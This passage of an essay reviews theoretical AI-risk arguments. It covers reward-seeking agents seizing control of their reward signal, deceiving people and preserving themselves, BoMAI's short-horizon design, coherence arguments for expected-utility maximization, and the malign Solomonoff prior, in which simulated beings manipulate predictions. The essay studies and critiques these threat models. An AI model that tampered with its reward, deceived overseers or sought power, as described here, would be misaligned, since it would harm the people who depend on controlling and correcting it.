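A system that plans for a million steps would choose seizure even if each estimate were wrong by 49,000. But if the chance of success were 70%, seizure wouldn't be worthwhile, no matter how many steps the system planned for.

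*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents tampering as "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward seriously. It adds that the mere possibility of tampering later would give the agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. In the example, the chance of success has to be above 80%, so a mere possibility isn't enough. But a patient system could work honestly until its chances improved, which is close to the scenario the paper describes.

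Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called BoMAI that is about as impractical as AIXI but has no reason to seek power over the outside world. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. Anything it could achieve outside would come too late to affect that episode's reward.

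AIXI's danger therefore depends not only on its uncomputability but also on how far ahead the agent looks and what its actions can affect. Whether BoMAI's safety result carries over to practical systems must be checked too, since the guarantee holds only in the limit of many episodes. The proofs that BoMAI learns to do its job as well as a human mentor also assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and this requirement is what makes BoMAI so impractical. Its designers hope that practical systems could use the same safety features, "with proper analysis and justification".

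### What the reward stands for

Designers usually want an agent to care about a task, and use the reward only as a sign of success. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't reliably learn to distinguish the task from the reward. Suppose people send a robot a reward whenever it cleans a room. The robot may conclude that they want a clean room, or that they want the reward itself to be sent. Both explanations fit every reward it has received, and no observation can refute the second. If the robot takes the second explanation seriously, it has a reason to interfere with how people send the reward.

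Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would kill everyone. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. The others are roughly that it sensibly weighs what it would gain and lose by learning, has no strong bias against the idea that its goal is the signal, can test that idea with little loss, has a very wide range of possible actions, and can beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible.

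These assumptions describe a very capable agent, but not one with infinite computing power. The phrase "at least as well as people do" even gives a rough threshold for how capable the agent must be. The assumptions are still uncertain, and Cohen's essay assigns each one a probability to argue that the overall risk of catastrophe is above 35%.

Critics question whether training by reward produces a system that tries to get reward. Training makes a network more likely to repeat whatever earned reward before, but the network might do so without having reward as a goal. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this objection. Studying AIXI can't settle the question, because AIXI seeks reward by definition.

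Cohen and colleagues also discuss several remedies, though they have concerns about all of them. One is to make the agent short-sighted, as in BoMAI. Another is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. These remedies change what the agent aims for or how hard it tries, and could apply to an agent with any amount of computing power.

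Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result for fixed goals that leave out some of what people care about. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues such a goal causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results. This result fits the carry-over test well because the danger begins before capabilities are perfect.

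### Avoiding exploitation

The second argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms of expected utility and so act as an expected-utility maximizer. The reasoning is that an agent that violates the axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss, and that developers and competition will remove such weaknesses. Bales rejects this argument but thinks weaker versions may succeed.

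The ideal enters the argument through a theorem that applies only to agents whose preferences always satisfy four axioms. At least one of these axioms, continuity, is not well enough supported. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether its chance is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. This violates continuity and may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for each penny, so nobody has trapped it into a certain loss.

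In his 2023 post *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the threat of exploitation supports completeness either. Suppose an agent owns a painting and has no preference between it and a sculpture, even if someone adds or subtracts $10. It might swap the painting for the sculpture, then swap the sculpture for the painting minus $10. It can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, though its preferences would still be incomplete.

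Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. Once the agent gives up the painting, its rule makes it act as though it preferred the sculpture to the painting minus $10.

Bales also doubts that competition will remove every weakness. Three company directors who each have consistent preferences can still, by majority vote, choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition. A weakness does harm only if someone finds it and can use it, and a consistent agent can still give in to threats or act on false information. Developers might gain more by teaching an AI about finance than by removing its last inconsistency.

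An AI that designs a successor may not want to remove its own inconsistencies from the successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor could not hold all three preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then replace C with A if it could, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

In simple swaps, an agent that is only nearly impossible to exploit still acts almost as if each option had a fixed money value. Suppose nobody can gain more than one cent by taking it once through any series of swaps that ends where it started. Then we can give its options money values such that it never overpays for a swap by more than a cent. For example, it might pay 50 cents to swap an apple for a banana, pay 30 cents to swap the banana for a carrot, and accept 79 cents to swap the carrot for an apple. If we value the apple at 0 cents, the banana at 50 and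 the carrot at 80, it overpays only on the last swap, by one cent.

This quantifies the argument, but it doesn't cover risky choices, and the argument doesn't show that competition will reduce the loss to a cent. Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation will probably bring AI closer to expected-utility maximization than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it often encounters. Even this effect could be weak, because Camara showed that choosing consistently can conflict with getting good results.

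Learning that an AI maximizes expected utility would also tell us little. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for the apple seems to have circular preferences. But we can also say that it values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. If there are no limits on what an agent may value, any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility.

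To predict what an AI will do, we have to assume something about its goals. Bales gives the example of an AI that wants to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on where or when. It would probably seek resources and try to survive, since both would help it win more games. An agent with slightly inconsistent preferences would have the same reasons to do both, so this prediction depends on the goal rather than on perfect consistency.

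### Manipulated predictions

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior, the set of weights Solomonoff induction gives to programs, is "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) details the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone in another universe is using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could then make the part of their universe that the program outputs match that person's observations. Once the program had gained enough weight, they could change the output at a crucial moment to influence a decision.

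Programs like this can be short because the beings work out the plan themselves, so the code doesn't have to include it. Xu estimates that a universe containing such beings might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so specifying the universe would take up only a tiny part of any program that fitted those observations.

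The manipulators' influence depends on how long their program is compared with an honest one, and nobody knows which is shorter. If the manipulators' program is 10 bits shorter, it has about 1,000 times the weight. Past observations can't change this ratio, because both programs have predicted all of them correctly.

Cole Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong. If the mixture gives substantial weight to being in a simulation, Wyeth reasoned, then perhaps we should too, and nobody is being tricked. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains that this reply overlooked the fact that Solomonoff induction doesn't favor hypotheses in which it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. An honest program therefore needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to a thinking being rather than a point inside a star or a dust cloud. The manipulators care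 only about beings that make decisions, so their program needs many fewer bits to pick out such a sensor.

Wyeth now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed, but still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". The manipulators' program also loses weight whenever it predicts an interference that doesn't happen, though its influence may last a long time.

The argument depends on ignoring how long programs run. A predictor that allows each program a million steps per bit would exclude any program that has to simulate a universe until life evolves. A milder rule, such as dividing each program's weight by its running time, might not. For a program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, this division has the same effect as adding 332 bits, or about 42 bytes, to its length, which is very little for a program of more than a million bytes.

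Limiting running time doesn't make a predictor safe. Even a predictor guaranteed to make at most 20 mistakes could make one when it does the most harm. A commenter on Wyeth's post worries that the best program within the time limit could be a predictor with its own goals that predicts accurately until a false prediction would help it. This version of the worry doesn't require simulated universes or unlimited time, but it does require a program with such goals to be short and fast enough, which nobody has shown.

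nostalgebraist raises another problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* Beings inside a program can't calculate the universal prior, or simulate anyone who uses it, because it is uncomputable. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but practical methods tend to favour fast programs, and the beings' own program is extremely slow. They could therefore influence the ideal predictor without being able to work out what to make it predict, or understand a practical one without being able to influence it.

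One commenter replies that the beings don't need to simulate everything. An expert who wants to sway a government can guess how it chooses whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

The two also disagree about whether a good approximation would behave like the ideal. nostalgebraist suspects this is a singular limit, like that of the melting crystal. In the exact version, the prior contains beings who calculate that same prior. In an approximate version, these beings calculate a rougher prior, which may contain beings who calculate an even rougher one, and the errors could build up. The commenter expects the approximation to work, because chess programs can play well even if they treat moves far ahead as random. Another commenter points out that studying this further requires a mathematical model.

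David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing". If so, a version of the argument could apply to AI systems that don't resemble AIXI. But we would need evidence about how those systems reason about simulations, which the length of the shortest programs wouldn't provide.

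### What holds before the limit

Conclusions that depend on one option being much better than another tend to hold even when the agent's estimates contain errors. Conclusions that require exact consistency or unlimited computing time are less secure.

| Conclusion | Does it hold before the limit? |
|---|---|
| An agent that seeks long-term reward will seize control of it if success is likely enough | Yes, with a calculable margin for error |
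| AI trained with rewards will seek reward | Undecided, and ideal agents can't settle it |
| The risk of exploitation pushes AI towards consistent choices | Probably, but nobody knows how far |
| Advanced AI will maximize expected utility exactly in all its choices | No, unless its range of choices is simple enough |
| Beings in simulated universes will manipulate predictions | Not under a strict time limit; otherwise undecided |
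| A predictor with few total errors can still fail at a crucial moment | Yes |
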